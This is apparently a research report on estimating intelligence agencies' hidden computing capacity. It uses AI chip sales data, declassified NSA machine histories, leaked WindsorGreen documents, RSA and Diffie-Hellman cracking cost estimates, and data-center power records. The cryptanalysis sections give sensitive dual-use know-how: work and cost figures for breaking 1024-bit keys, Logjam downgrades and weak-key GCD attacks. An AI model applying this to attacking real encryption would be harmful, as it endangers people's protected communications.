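These figures are already far out of date. About 4 million H100-equivalents were sold in the last quarter of 2025, and Epoch AI finds that quarterly additions have grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, or 26 percent a quarter. If that rate continued, the total sold reached about 31 million by the middle of 2026 and 39 million by the end of September. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that total compute grew by a factor of 2.6 in a year, and applying that rate to a total of about 12 million gives the same mid-2026 figure. Both calculations use Epoch AI's sales data, so their agreement is a check on the arithmetic more than on the total.

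Shipments of Google's chips fit the projection. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, which supplies them, doubled its shipments in the third quarter, to 2 million H100-equivalents. The projection adds almost 8 million in that quarter. Google's chips would be about a quarter of that, which is plausible because Google already owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute. Nvidia's figures could still bring the total below the projection, because Nvidia had booked no sales of Rubin, its newest generation of chips, by the end of July.

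Liang's figures are inconsistent with estimated chip sales. If 12 million H100-equivalents were 27 percent of deployed compute, the total deployed in July was about 44 million, well above the 31 million that manufacturers had probably sold. Most likely, the 12 million includes the planned capacity of unfinished sites, but the percentage does not. The 31 million total is safer to use.

If everyone outside the hyperscalers and China still had 24 percent in September 2026, they had 9.4 million H100-equivalents. That percentage may well have changed. The hyperscalers' share had risen from 63 percent in early 2024 to 71 percent at the end of 2025, but Nvidia said that its other customers led its growth in the quarter that ended in January 2026. Either way, the upper limit on what agencies might own roughly doubled in nine months because companies bought more chips, not because of any new evidence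 about an agency.

### What the sales figures miss

Hardware that the same agency uses can end up in quite different places in these inventories, depending on who designed it, who owns it and when it was sold:

| Hardware an agency uses | List of clusters | Estimate of owners |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia servers in its own secret building | Absent | "Other" |
| Nvidia servers that a contractor owns and runs for it | Absent unless publicized, then private | "Other" |
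| AI chips in a classified Amazon data center | Absent unless publicized, then private | Amazon |
| Nvidia chips sold before 2022 | Absent unless publicized | Absent |
| Chips of its own design | Absent | Absent |

The last row could contain the largest omission. Epoch AI tracks the main AI chips of only six designers: Amazon, AMD, Cambricon, Google, Huawei and Nvidia. A count of AI compute doesn't need to include an agency's key-search chips, but an agency could in principle also order its own AI chips. This seems less likely than a large stock of special-purpose code-breaking hardware, because the agency would have to pay for a chip design and the software to use it, when it could buy Nvidia's products much more easily.

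Older chips make little difference to the world total. The sales data begin in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for the other designers. Epoch AI's table lists about 700,000 Nvidia A100 chips sold in 2022, each worth a little under a third of an H100. Together they come to about 220,000 H100-equivalents, or 1 percent of everything sold by the end of 2025. If an agency bought 20,000 A100s in 2021, the data would omit about 6,300 H100-equivalents, which might be a substantial part of the agency's own total.

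Smuggled chips cause a different error. Nvidia counted them as sales, so they are in the world total but not among official Chinese purchases. Epoch AI's central estimate for Nvidia compute sold officially to China since 2022 is only 400,000 H100-equivalents, so the smuggled stock may be larger. A Chinese agency that used smuggled chips would be outside the official "China" category. Epoch AI now shows smuggled chips as a separate category, but it does not know how much the buyers in the two categories overlap.

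Classified cloud services are probably the most important omission for AI. Epoch AI tracks who owns chips, not who uses them, so the chips behind these services are included in the hyperscalers' 14.2 million. The 3.3 million is therefore not an upper limit on the number of chips agencies can use.

The only public count of AI chips by user covers five companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives central estimates for December 2025 of 1.74 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.00 million for Meta's AI laboratory and 0.62 million for SpaceXAI, which includes xAI. These add up to 6.1 million, or 38 percent of the 16 million that were probably running. The other 10 million or so had no named user. Most of them surely served ordinary business, such as choosing what to show people on social media, but the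 10 million also includes any compute that governments rented. The ranges are wide even for companies that researchers study closely. DeepMind's runs from 1.0 to 2.5 million, so the uncertainty about one laboratory is larger than most plausible figures for an agency's rented chips.

Secrecy affects counts by country less. In October 2026, Epoch AI published estimates, based on customs records and domestic production, that put 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 in the United States and about 10 percent in China. Because this method does not require the buyer's name, Nvidia servers in an NSA building would count toward the American total unless the customs data were wrong or incomplete. However, the totals do not separate government from private computing, so they don't show how much of the 72 percent the government holds.

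## Evidence from declassified histories and leaked documents

Rankings and chip counts are likely to miss machines that an intelligence agency builds around its own chips. Most of what outsiders know about such machines comes from papers that the NSA released decades later or that someone exposed by mistake. These papers explain what the machines were for, and a few give speeds and delivery dates.

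### Harvest

Harvest was a code-breaking computer that IBM delivered to the NSA in early 1962. It grew out of Stretch, an IBM research program to build a computer 100 to 200 times as powerful as the best then in existence. IBM offered the agency the first Stretch machine in 1955 for $3.5 million, according to the NSA's internal *History of NSA General Purpose Electronic Digital Computers* (1964). The agency's technical staff considered this a great bargain but turned it down, because the fast memory was unproven and the design did not suit their work. Instead, the agency paid IBM just under $2 million for studies of the memory, the tape drives and a design of its own.

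The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which was responsible for nuclear weapons, accepted much the same offer. It needed to solve very large systems of equations, the task that the LINPACK benchmark times today. The NSA cared more about moving huge volumes of data through the machine than about calculation. IBM therefore planned a shared central processor with two additions, a floating-point unit for the AEC and a streaming unit for the NSA.

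The streaming unit took two streams of characters from memory, compared or combined them one character at a time, and sent a third stream back. It could also look characters up in a table, replace them, or add one to a counter in memory. A single pass could therefore count how often each character occurred, a basic technique in cryptanalysis. An ordinary computer needed several instructions for every character. The finished Harvest also included the AEC's floating-point unit, so it could have run a test like LINPACK, but the score would have measured the part of the machine that mattered least to the NSA.

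In 1957, a group of 14 programmers and three engineers estimated how long the proposed machine would take on 15 typical NSA problems. According to Snyder (1977), in *Influence of U.S. Cryptologic Organizations on the Digital Computer Industry*, they expected it to be 100 to 200 times faster than the equipment then in use in most cases. For jobs that were mostly sorting, they expected it to be 50 to 100 times faster than the IBM 705, a commercial data-processing computer. The finished machine fell short of the design. Its streaming unit took 0.3 microseconds per character instead of 0.2, which would have cut a 100-fold speedup to about 67-fold on jobs limited by that unit. It also arrived 15 months late and cost 32 percent more than planned.

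Even so, Harvest shows how badly a count of commercial machines can understate capacity. Delivery and return dates in the NSA's history show that the agency had four 705s in January 1962. If Harvest sorted as fast as even 50 of them, an outsider who knew only about the 705s would have missed more than 90 percent of the five machines' combined sorting capacity.

According to a 1960s efficiency report cited by i360Gov, Harvest took 3 hours and 50 minutes to scan more than seven million messages of about 500 characters each for any of 7,000 words and phrases. That is about 250,000 characters a second, or one-thirteenth of the streaming unit's top speed, so an estimate of a secret machine's real output based on its specifications may be much too high. A modern server that searches a gigabyte a second, the rate assumed earlier for sorting traffic, would need three and a half seconds to scan the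 same messages.

Harvest had no successor. The NSA retired it in 1976, according to NSA's *Computer Development* (2021), a museum page. By the end of its 14 years of service, its special-purpose design had lost its advantage. The Cray-1, a commercial supercomputer, could by then beat it "at nearly any task, including text processing", according to a 2026 IEEE Spectrum article that a reader quotes in a comment on Schneier (2026), *On the NSA's Supercomputer from the 1960s*.

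Harvest was only partly secret. Snyder notes that a 1962 book by Stretch's designers describes it in a chapter called "A Non-Arithmetic Extension", so computer engineers could read about the architecture the year the machine was delivered. The agency declassified a batch of its own design papers in 2010, according to fpgacpu.ca's *HARVEST*.

### What the NSA feared in 1995

In Burke's *It Wasn't All Magic*, a declassified NSA history, a retired senior officer says the agency drove the computer industry in the early days, kept pace with it in the 1960s, lost ground in the 1970s and struggled to keep up in the 1980s. According to Fox News' *Declassified govt report details decades of NSA computer spying*, the same history calls the NSA arguably the world's largest single user of advanced computers. Both can be true, since an agency can buy more computers than anyone else without controlling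 what manufacturers build.

*NSA and the Supercomputer Industry* discusses that problem. The top-secret article appeared in the winter 1995 issue of the NSA's internal journal, *Cryptologic Quarterly*, and the agency released it in 2012 with the author's name blacked out. He was the assistant technical director of an office in charge of cryptanalytic processing, and the opinions are his own, according to a note on the first page.

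He wrote that the NSA had built "the largest single-site, single-mission supercomputer complex in the world". If he meant Fort Meade, this conflicts with the TOP500's estimate from about the same time, which ranked the site third, and with Ahrendt's list, which ranked it second. He was in a far better position than the lists' compilers to know what the agency had, but he gave no speed or number of machines, and "single-mission" may have excluded laboratories that served many kinds of users. He was also arguing for government support of the industry, which gave him a reason to stress the agency's size. His statement makes it more likely that the outside lists missed machines at Fort Meade, but it is not detailed enough to correct their totals.

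According to the article, cryptanalysts used supercomputers to study unknown ciphers, develop attacks and run those attacks every day. Some of the attacks ended up in "special-purpose devices", the agency's term for machines built for one job. The agency therefore had both kinds of hardware in 1995, and the special-purpose devices often began as programs on supercomputers.

The author had doubts about massively parallel machines, which split a problem among hundreds of processors that each have their own memory. They were cheap for their theoretical speed, but most programmers fell far short of that speed, and the NSA approached it only by using its best people. The agency still preferred vector supercomputers, which have fewer, more powerful processors that share a large memory, for much of its research. Two massively parallel machines, the CM-5 and the T3D, account for more than four-fifths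 of the TOP500's estimate for Fort Meade, so the site's most valuable computers may have been ones that added little to the estimate.

He mainly feared that Cray Research, the only company he thought could meet the agency's hardest requirements, would fail. Sales of systems costing more than $10 million were falling by almost half each year. Sixteen American supercomputer makers had failed or left the business, and two more were in bankruptcy. The agency's software for Cray machines represented close to $3 billion of development work, and moving it to another design would be slow and expensive. He wanted the government to treat the industry as a defense asset, loosen export controls and pay for more research.

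He thought it highly unlikely that Cray Research would go out of business within five years. Silicon Graphics bought it about a year later, in 1996. Cray computers survived the sale, so the forecast was not plainly wrong, but the independent company he wanted to protect no longer existed.

His forecast about clusters was worse. He foresaw that networked workstations might replace massively parallel machines after 2000, but he thought they would not suit the agency's research until business customers demanded faster connections and more memory. Clusters began taking over supercomputing around 2000, and he did not mention the cheap PCs and free software that made them so successful.

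The article also implies a rough upper limit on the NSA's spending at Cray Research. Cray had revenue of about $950 million a year, and according to the article, the NSA alone could not keep the company healthy, so the agency's annual purchases from Cray must have been well below that figure. Because the agency relied on commercial products for most of its cryptanalysis, a complete count of supercomputer sales in 1995 would have included much of its capacity, just as Nvidia's revenue would include an agency's AI chips today.

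### WindsorBlue and WindsorGreen

The most detailed public evidence on a recent code-breaking machine comes from a disk drive left online without a password. In December 2016, an American security researcher was using Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, when he found what appeared to be a backup drive at New York University's Institute for Mathematics and Advanced Supercomputing. According to The Intercept, which calls him Adam to protect his job, the drive held dozens of documents on a joint project of the university, IBM and the Department of Defense. He alerted the university, which took the files down.

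The papers run to hundreds of pages and date from 2005 to 2012. They describe WindsorGreen, a computer for the kind of mathematics that underlies encryption, and its predecessor, WindsorBlue. No government agency had classified them, but some carried warnings that limited them to US government agencies, and some jobs on the project required a top-secret clearance. A 164-page description of the machine lists Gregory Chudnovsky, a mathematician who ran the institute with his brother David, as an author. Adam said David Chudnovsky had confirmed to him by telephone that the university was part of the project. The Intercept could not reach Chudnovsky, IBM did not respond, and the NSA declined to comment.

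WindsorGreen's central component was an ASIC, a redesign of the WindsorBlue chip that moved it from 90-nanometer to 32-nanometer technology. IBM expected at least twice the performance from half the area and aimed for half the power. Meeting those targets would have at least quadrupled performance per watt. An agency with 10 megawatts of WindsorBlue chips could then have doubled its speed on 5 megawatts, or quadrupled it on the same 10.

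Those targets were modest for such a large step in manufacturing. If a circuit shrinks in full proportion, going from 90 to 32 nanometers fits (90/32)^2, or about eight times, as much circuitry into the same area. A chip half the size would therefore have room for about four times the original circuitry, but IBM promised only that it would be at least twice as fast. Real circuits rarely shrink that neatly, and the chip could have exceeded IBM's minimum. Still, the redesign alone would not have transformed what the agency could break, since searching keys four times as fast makes up for only two extra bits of key length.

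The targets are also relative to WindsorBlue, whose speed is not public, so outsiders depend for the absolute scale on three people who read the documents for The Intercept. Çetin Kaya Koç, who directs a cryptography laboratory at the University of California, Santa Barbara, had seen nothing like the machine and said it was "beyond what is commercially or academically available". He also considered its purpose, and could think of no reason to build something so expensive except code-breaking and some problems in computational biology.

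After what he called a "cursory inspection" of the power and performance figures, the hardware researcher Andrew "Bunnie" Huang guessed that WindsorGreen "pretty much wipes the floor" with the TOP500's machines on anything related to cryptography. He put it "many orders of magnitude" ahead of the fastest machines he had known of. His comparison covers only cryptography, and according to The Intercept, the machine would perform very poorly at other work.

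Huang was more restrained when he gave a number. "Wildly guessing", he said that some classes of algorithms had become about 100 times weaker against brute force. That is equivalent to shortening a key by less than seven bits. A user could nearly cancel the loss by adding to a password one character chosen at random from the 95 on a standard keyboard. Huang also said that long keys and recent algorithms should remain safe, and that the machine would have been most useful against algorithms that already had a weakness, such as SHA-1, an aging method of computing digital fingerprints of files that was still widely used in 2013.

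The third reviewer, a specialist in computer architecture and security who asked to remain anonymous, thought the machine was most likely meant to guess the passwords that protect data. It might also have helped break older, 1024-bit keys for RSA, a common encryption system. The papers do not name an agency, but the reviewer assumed the customer was the NSA because of the machine's obvious use.

None of the three reviewers could test a machine, and few others could check their reading. Schneier (2017), in *NSA Brute-Force Keysearch Machine*, complained that The Intercept had withheld most of the documents and that outsiders therefore did not know what key lengths the machine could search, which of the two main families of encryption it was designed to attack, or whether it tried random keys or likely passwords. The reviewers' agreement is good evidence that the design was unusual and meant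 for code-breaking, but Huang's "many orders of magnitude" is too vague, and based on too quick a look, to use in an estimate of capacity.

### The buyers

Secret documents leaked in 2013 by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, make the link to the NSA much stronger. The New York drive contained a drawing of an IBM computer called Cyclops, apparently an ancestor of the Windsor machines, and a GCHQ paper from Snowden's files describes Cyclops as an "NSA/IBM joint development". The Intercept lists WindsorBlue among the machines the NSA used.

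By 2012, GCHQ had also begun to look into acquiring WindsorBlue and, if a project board approved, into buying the infrastructure to house it at Benhall, its headquarters. In a paper on high-performance computing that year, GCHQ explained that its Password Recovery Service had seen a rapid rise in encrypted traffic over the previous 18 months, and that its targets were using more kinds of encryption and choosing better passwords. The paper supports the anonymous reviewer's guess about passwords, but it does not show that GCHQ bought the machine.

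The Norwegian newspaper Dagbladet reported in April 2014, again from a Snowden document, that the Norwegian Intelligence Service had bought a computer called STEELWINTER that was based on WindsorBlue. The Intercept's account of that report says the purchase was part of a $100 million overhaul of the service's intelligence processing, so that figure is only an upper limit on the computer's price. It also says the Norwegians were developing decryption software with the NSA. The Snowden document does not give a delivery date. The Norwegian service told Dagbladet only that it handled large amounts of data and needed "a relatively high computing power".

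These papers therefore support a count of at least two WindsorBlue systems, one at the NSA and one on order for Norway, and possibly a third in Britain. They do not support counting any WindsorGreen systems. The number of chips in each system is not public, so even an exact count of systems would not give their capacity.

### From plans to machines

It is tempting to assume that such a detailed design led to a large installation. The NSA's early projects, whose outcomes Snyder recorded, show how unreliable that assumption is:

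| Project | Original plan | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NOMAD, a high-speed sorting machine | One large system | Canceled in 1954 after three test tape drives |
| BOGART, a computer for preparing data | Two | Five |
| SOLO, a desk-sized transistor computer | Many | One |

An outsider relying on BOGART's first contract would have missed more than half of the machines. Relying on the plan for SOLO would have led to a large overcount, because the first machine took about a year to debug and the agency dropped the rest. Snyder also says that a surprisingly large proportion of the agency's development projects produced useful equipment, but as a former employee writing in an agency journal, Snyder was not a neutral judge.

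WindsorGreen had better prospects than NOMAD or SOLO. Its predecessor worked well enough to attract foreign buyers, IBM planned to reuse much of the existing system, and IBM was still reporting progress on the chip in December 2012. WindsorGreen was probably built, but the published papers don't show whether there was one system or several dozen.

According to the project's own estimates, WindsorGreen would be completed in 2014 at the earliest. If it entered service that year and lasted as long as Harvest, it would run until 2028, so it could still be in use. It would now be a poor guide to the agency's best equipment, though, because chip manufacturing has advanced well beyond 32 nanometers. A successor seems likely, but no public document describes one.

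Researchers also cannot extrapolate from the leaked machines to the hidden ones. WindsorGreen became public because a university partner left a drive open, which could not have happened to a project confined to the agency's own buildings. Snowden's files contain only what one contractor could copy, and they stop in 2013. They include that year's intelligence budget, but it lists spending rather than machines. Declassified papers have the opposite bias, since the agency chooses what to release and when. It released the 1995 article after 17 years and the Harvest design papers after about half a century. With a 17-year delay, a 2012 paper on WindsorGreen's successor would come out in 2029.

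## Evidence from technical analysis of what the machines can do

Outsiders cannot test an agency's machines, but they can calculate how much computing a particular feat of code-breaking would take. If leaked documents suggest that an agency has managed it, the calculation gives a rough indication of the size of its machine. The best-known argument of this kind is in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, a 2015 paper by Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues. It concerns Diffie-Hellman key exchange, which lets two computers agree on a secret key over a line that someone else may be tapping.

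### One prime, many connections

Both computers start from the same public prime number, p, and a public base, g. One picks a secret number a and sends the remainder of g^a after division by p. The other picks b and sends the remainder of g^b. Each then raises the number it received to the power of its own secret number and takes the remainder again, so both get the remainder of g^(ab). With p = 23, g = 5, a = 4 and b = 3, they send 4 and 10, and both get 18. An eavesdropper who sees the public numbers has to solve the discrete logarithm problem, which means working out a or b. This is trivial with numbers this small but extremely hard when p has 1,024 bits, or more than 300 decimal digits.

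The best public method for primes of this size, the number field sieve, first collects a very large number of relations among small primes (sieving) and then solves the resulting system of linear equations. Both steps depend only on p, so an eavesdropper can complete them before intercepting anything and then use the stored results to recover the secret in each connection with comparatively little extra work. An agency can also use the results to decrypt old traffic it has stored. RSA is less convenient to attack because each key contains a different number to factor.

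The large computation needed to break a prime would rarely be worth the money if every server had its own, but a handful of primes were very widely used. Members of the team estimated in a 2015 post on the blog Freedom to Tinker that a special-purpose machine able to break one 1024-bit prime a year would cost a few hundred million dollars. They thought the payoff for an intelligence agency would be enormous.

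Adrian and colleagues compared this possibility with leaked NSA documents and found that the agency's attacks on virtual private networks (VPNs), which carry encrypted traffic between offices or to remote workers, were consistent with such a break. The agency's system collected the key-exchange messages. An attacker needs these to compute a discrete logarithm, but not to exploit a weakness in the cipher that protects the traffic afterward. The documents also describe implants in particular targets' equipment, but according to Freedom to Tinker, these do not explain large-scale passive eavesdropping.

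This is a good argument against a broken cipher as the explanation, but it does not show that a giant computer was involved. A faulty random-number generator in VPN equipment would also make the same messages worth collecting, because an eavesdropper who can predict a or b does not need to solve the mathematical problem.

### What the public records imply

Public records are a better guide to the cost than designs for machines that nobody has publicly built, because cost estimates for those designs vary widely. *Architecture of a Quantum Multicomputer Optimized for Shor's Factoring Algorithm* cites an estimate of $10 million, with 2003 technology, for a machine that could factor one 1024-bit number a year. Even if a discrete logarithm takes three times as much work, the 2015 estimate is about ten times higher, despite twelve years of progress in chips.

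Factoring is a reasonable guide to discrete logarithms because the number field sieve is used to solve both. In *Comparing the difficulty of factorization and discrete logarithm*, Boudot, Gaudry and colleagues (2020) solved one problem of each kind at 795 bits on the same hardware. The discrete logarithm was about three times as hard, not at least ten times as researchers had commonly believed, according to UC San Diego's *New Record Set for Cracking Encryption Keys*. Both problems also took much less computation than earlier records had suggested.

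The largest number of this type publicly factored is RSA-896, which has 896 bits. Weis reports factoring it with Anthropic's model Claude on September 19, 2026 (*RSA-896*, 2026). Weis worked at Anthropic and ran the computation on idle GPUs, according to *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026). The record still stood on December 1, when the website *Is RSA broken?* (2026), which tracks such results, listed RSA-2048, the usual minimum key size today, as unbroken.

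A standard formula for the sieve puts the work of factoring a number N at roughly exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3)). The table uses it to compare the records with larger keys:

| Number | Bits | Work relative to RSA-250 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-250 | 829 | 1 | Factored in 2020 |
| RSA-260 | 862 | 2.6 | Factored in September 2026 |
| RSA-896 | 896 | 6.7 | Factored in September 2026 |
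| RSA-1024 | 1,024 | 200 | No public factorization |
| RSA-2048 | 2,048 | 2 × 10^11 | No public factorization |

Factoring RSA-250 took 2,700 core-years (a core-year is one processor core running for a year), according to *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020). The formula gives about 540,000 core-years for a 1024-bit key. Antipov (2026) reports in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* that cryptographers at Google DeepMind and two research institutions put the figure at 500,000 to 1 million. A discrete logarithm would take 1.5 to 3 million core-years if it is still three times as hard at that size. Doing 3 million core-years of work in one year would take about 23,000 servers with 128 cores each, the size of a large but ordinary data center.

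GPUs have changed the cost of factoring large numbers more than any new mathematics has. A team at the AI company Cognition factored RSA-260 in about 13.5 GPU-years, at a market price of roughly $400,000, according to *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026). Emmanuel Thomé, who helped factor RSA-250, told Scientific American in *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* that he had expected RSA-260 to take about three times as much work. That much work would take 8,100 core-years on the older processors, so each GPU did the work of about 600 of their cores.

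The same formula makes RSA-1024 about 78 times as hard to factor as RSA-260, which gives roughly 1,050 GPU-years and $31 million. *A Scenario-Based Evaluation* estimates about $30 million, but both estimates probably rely on the same curve, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. *Refined Analysis of the Asymptotic Complexity of the Number Field Sieve* (2020) advises caution in using this formula to extrapolate key sizes, because it keeps only the first terms of a series that diverges in the relevant range. However, the extrapolation from 862 to 1,024 bits is fairly short, and an error of a factor of two or three would not change the conclusion.

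Breaking a 1024-bit Diffie-Hellman prime would take an estimated 3,000 GPU-years and cost about $90 million. A cluster of 10,000 GPUs could do it in under four months. In 2015, evidence of such a break would have pointed to a very large or very specialized machine. Today it would suggest only about 3,000 GPUs for each prime broken per year, a small fraction of El Capitan's capacity if each GPU is comparable to an H100.

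Factoring one 2,048-bit RSA key would take about a billion times as much work as factoring a 1,024-bit key. All the AI chips sold by September 2026, equivalent to around 39 million H100s, would need about 30,000 years to do it. Evidence that an agency could read traffic protected by 2,048-bit keys would therefore point to a better algorithm or another way to get access. Code-breaking results are useful for estimating hardware only in a fairly narrow range of key sizes, between those that a university can break and those that nobody can.

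### Cheaper ways in

An agency that could afford the machine may still have had no reason to build it, because it could have read the same messages by stealing a key, persuading a company to hand one over, or tampering with the equipment before delivery. None of these methods takes much computing. The decrypted message would look the same whichever method the agency used, so it can't show whether the agency built the machine.

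Software flaws can also greatly reduce the computing power needed to break encryption. Adrian and colleagues discovered one, Logjam, which let an attacker positioned between two computers force their connection down to "export-grade" Diffie-Hellman, a version with 512-bit primes deliberately weakened to meet old US export rules. *diffie hellman discrete logs the nsa and you*, a set of slides from members of the team, puts factoring a 512-bit RSA key at less than one core-year, compared with about a million for 1,024 bits. An attacker who exploited the downgrade could therefore do with a few rented servers what would otherwise take a data center. However, the attacker has to interfere with the connection as it happens, so the flaw does not explain passive eavesdropping.

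Badly generated RSA keys are another example. If two keys share a prime factor, an attacker can find it by computing their greatest common divisor, which is easy even for huge numbers. *An Efficient All-to-All GCD Algorithm for Low Entropy RSA Key Factorization* (2024) tested methods of searching up to 120,000 1024-bit keys at once for shared factors. With the better method, the running time grew almost in proportion to the number of keys. An agency could break the defective keys in such a collection without a supercomputer, although it could not choose which keys were defective.

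A service that signs whatever a caller sends it may also let an attacker do much of what a broken key would allow. According to Antipov, DeepMind's AI agents forged a 1024-bit RSA signature using 391 core-years of computation, less than a thousandth of what factoring the key would take. The attack needs about 4 billion responses from the signing service and does not reveal the key. DeepMind ran it against a software simulator, so it is still some way from being practical.

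The inference could also underestimate an agency's hardware. An agency that built one machine could have built five, to break more primes or to break them faster, and the traffic it can read would not show how many it had. The Logjam estimate is good evidence that a wealthy state could have afforded the computation in 2015, but it is weak evidence that a particular machine existed, and it sets no upper limit on the agency's hardware.

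### AI and the price of an attack

AI-assisted work in 2026 has mostly made known attacks easier to carry out. *A Scenario-Based Evaluation* attributes the RSA-260 and RSA-896 records to the unchanged number field sieve, with AI doing the programming, tuning and management of the GPUs. It estimates that AI cut the projects' calendar time by a factor of four to eight. Agencies have employed specialists for this kind of engineering for decades, so they may have gained less from AI than outsiders did.

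Savings from attacking many keys together could matter more. *Batch NFS* (2014), by Bernstein and Lange, showed how a machine can share work among many RSA keys, which lowers the cost of breaking each one. According to Antipov, a newer DeepMind proposal would make each additional 1024-bit key about 30 times cheaper to break, after preparation that costs about as much as breaking one key. At $30 million for a single key, a hundred keys would cost about $130 million instead of $3 billion. Nobody has implemented the method, but if it works, RSA will lose much of the advantage it had over systems with shared primes because its users have separate keys.

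As with key searches, a new mathematical weakness can save more work than any hardware budget could. Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found an attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, that would require keys twice as long for the same security. According to *What AI Cannot Solve* (2026), neither this attack nor a related one on a simplified version of the AES cipher compromised any deployed system.

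In November 2026, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported hearing that OpenAI or Anthropic might have found a fast way to factor large numbers on ordinary computers. BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026) traced the rumor to a likely source, six AI-written papers from Google. Charles Guillemet, chief technology officer of the security company Ledger, pointed out that the papers prove the known speed of the number field sieve rather than improve it. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed on December 5 could still lower the estimates above if they affect RSA or Diffie-Hellman. Lower estimates would mean that an agency could have achieved its known successes with less hardware.

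### Code-breaking and AI as workloads

A code-breaking machine's value for AI depends on how far the two kinds of work overlap:

| Work | Main operations | Memory and network |
|---|---|---|
| Key search | Bit shuffles, logic, integer addition | Very little of either |
| Sieving | Integer arithmetic at scattered memory addresses | Much memory, little networking |
| Linear algebra for the sieve | Sparse matrices, exact integers | High memory bandwidth, fast network |
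| Traffic search | Comparing bytes | Fast storage and network intake |
| AI training | Dense low-precision matrix multiplication | High memory bandwidth, very fast network |
| AI inference (running a finished model) | Dense low-precision matrix multiplication | High memory bandwidth, fast links among a few chips |

Dense and sparse linear algebra put very different demands on a chip. Multiplying two dense 10,000 × 10,000 matrices takes 2 × 10^12 operations on 200 million numbers, so the chip can do 10,000 operations for every number it fetches. In a sparse matrix, almost every entry is zero, and the chip does only about two operations for each nonzero entry it fetches.

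Each second, an H100 can do about 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations but fetch only about 3.35 × 10^12 bytes from memory. At one operation per byte, sparse algebra would use less than 0.2 percent of the chip's peak arithmetic speed. A sensible designer of a machine for sparse algebra would spend the money on memory and connections and leave out most of the arithmetic units that make a chip good at AI.

Memory bandwidth can also limit inference. Generating one token for one user with a model of 100 billion 8-bit parameters requires fetching all 100 gigabytes of them from memory, so a single H100's bandwidth would allow only about 33 tokens a second. Operators serve many users at once so that each fetch produces tokens for all of them. Memory bandwidth limits reading intercepted text even less, because the model can process many tokens together. An agency that mainly sifts documents could therefore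 use more of its chips' arithmetic speed than a chatbot that serves one person at a time.

Networking matters most for training, because thousands of chips work on the same model and have to exchange results at every step. A finished model often fits on a single server, so ten thousand H100s spread over a dozen secure sites could be nearly as useful for running models as they would be at one site, but they would be much less useful for training one large model.

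### What each kind of machine is worth

| Hardware | Training | Inference | Value in a count of AI compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptanalytic ASICs | None | None | Zero or close to it |
| Older processor clusters | Very poor | Small models or slow jobs | Their low-precision speed, usually small |
| Storage and search systems | Very poor | Small models at best | Close to zero |
| Modern GPU clusters | Good with a fast network | Good | Full |

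Key-search ASICs need hardly any memory, so they could not hold a large language model even if they could be made to multiply matrices. A more flexible code-breaking design might do some other work, as WindsorGreen apparently could, but so poorly that it would add a negligible amount to a count of national compute.

General-purpose clusters have some value for AI, but they lose it quickly. Even if the anonymous government Cray of 2014 had a low-precision peak of 10^16 operations per second, it would have matched only five H100s, though it drew enough power to run about 1,000. New machines can also score low. LineShine's mixed-precision score equals the peak speed of only about 4,000 H100s, though it draws enough power to run about 28,000.

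A system can search large amounts of data without having much AI capacity. Thirteen servers could search everything on the 100-gigabit link described earlier. To process the same volume of plain text as it arrived, a 100-billion-parameter model would need more than 300,000 H100s, all running at their theoretical peak. The servers' processors could run a small model on selected messages, but the disks that fill most of a storage hall add no computing capacity.

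Counts of national compute should include GPUs in full even if an agency bought them to break codes, because the agency could use them for AI by loading different software. In *cuda-mpqs* (2026), Heinrichs and Januszewski describe factoring software that runs every stage on GPUs, and they used a cluster of H100s to factor RSA-140. The RSA-896 computation ran on an AI company's spare chips.

A baseline should include GPUs that spend all year on cryptanalysis, even though they do no AI work, because it measures what a state could do and an agency can change a computing schedule in a day without telling anyone. If the count excluded these GPUs, a government could shrink its declared stock by describing them as code-breaking equipment. To measure training capacity, the count should also record how many GPUs share a site and a fast network.

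### Power as potential

Replacing the machines in a hall takes longer than changing software but much less time than building a new site. In a close commercial parallel, several Bitcoin mining companies, whose ASICs are useless for AI, have moved into AI by installing GPUs in their existing buildings and keeping the power connections. A code-breaking hall therefore has some potential value for AI, and a baseline should list that potential separately from the chips already there.

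Suppose an agency has 5,000 H100s, a processor cluster with a low-precision peak of 10^17 operations per second, a large storage system, and a hall of key-search ASICs that draws 30 megawatts of IT power. Its current AI compute is about 5,050 H100-equivalents, 50 of them from the processor cluster. After a refit, the ASIC hall could hold another 20,000 H100s at 1.5 kilowatts each. Reporting a total of 25,050 would overstate the agency's current compute fivefold, but leaving out the 20,000 would hide its easiest way to expand.

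The potential figure is an upper limit. AI servers concentrate heat in a small space, and a hall designed for disks or older computers may not have enough cooling to run them at its full power capacity. The agency would also have to buy the GPUs and give up the code-breaking machines they replaced.

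## Evidence from buildings, electricity and cooling

The number of AI chips an agency could install depends on its available power and cooling, which are the hardest parts of a computing center to hide. An agency can buy servers quietly, but a 60-megawatt hall needs a substation, a water supply and several hundred million dollars of construction. Public records of that work give good figures for two large NSA sites and partial ones for a few others, but contain almost nothing about the machines inside.

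### The paper trail

Congress pays for military buildings project by project, and the Defense Department publishes its requests. The department's *FY 2012 Military Construction Project Data* (2011) includes a form for the NSA's headquarters at Fort Meade. Under "mission", the form has only the words "Agency activities are classified". The next two pages list the electrical capacity of a new computing center, the strength of its floor and the cost of its security perimeter.

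Most of the budget for the main facility at Fort Meade was for power and cooling. Electrical and mechanical systems accounted for $343 million of the $568 million, and the building shells for only $50.5 million. At the NSA's data center in Utah, electrical and mechanical systems made up about three-quarters of the main facility's cost. The Fort Meade form also lists $112 million from other accounts for equipment, furniture and security fittings, but it does not describe any computers.

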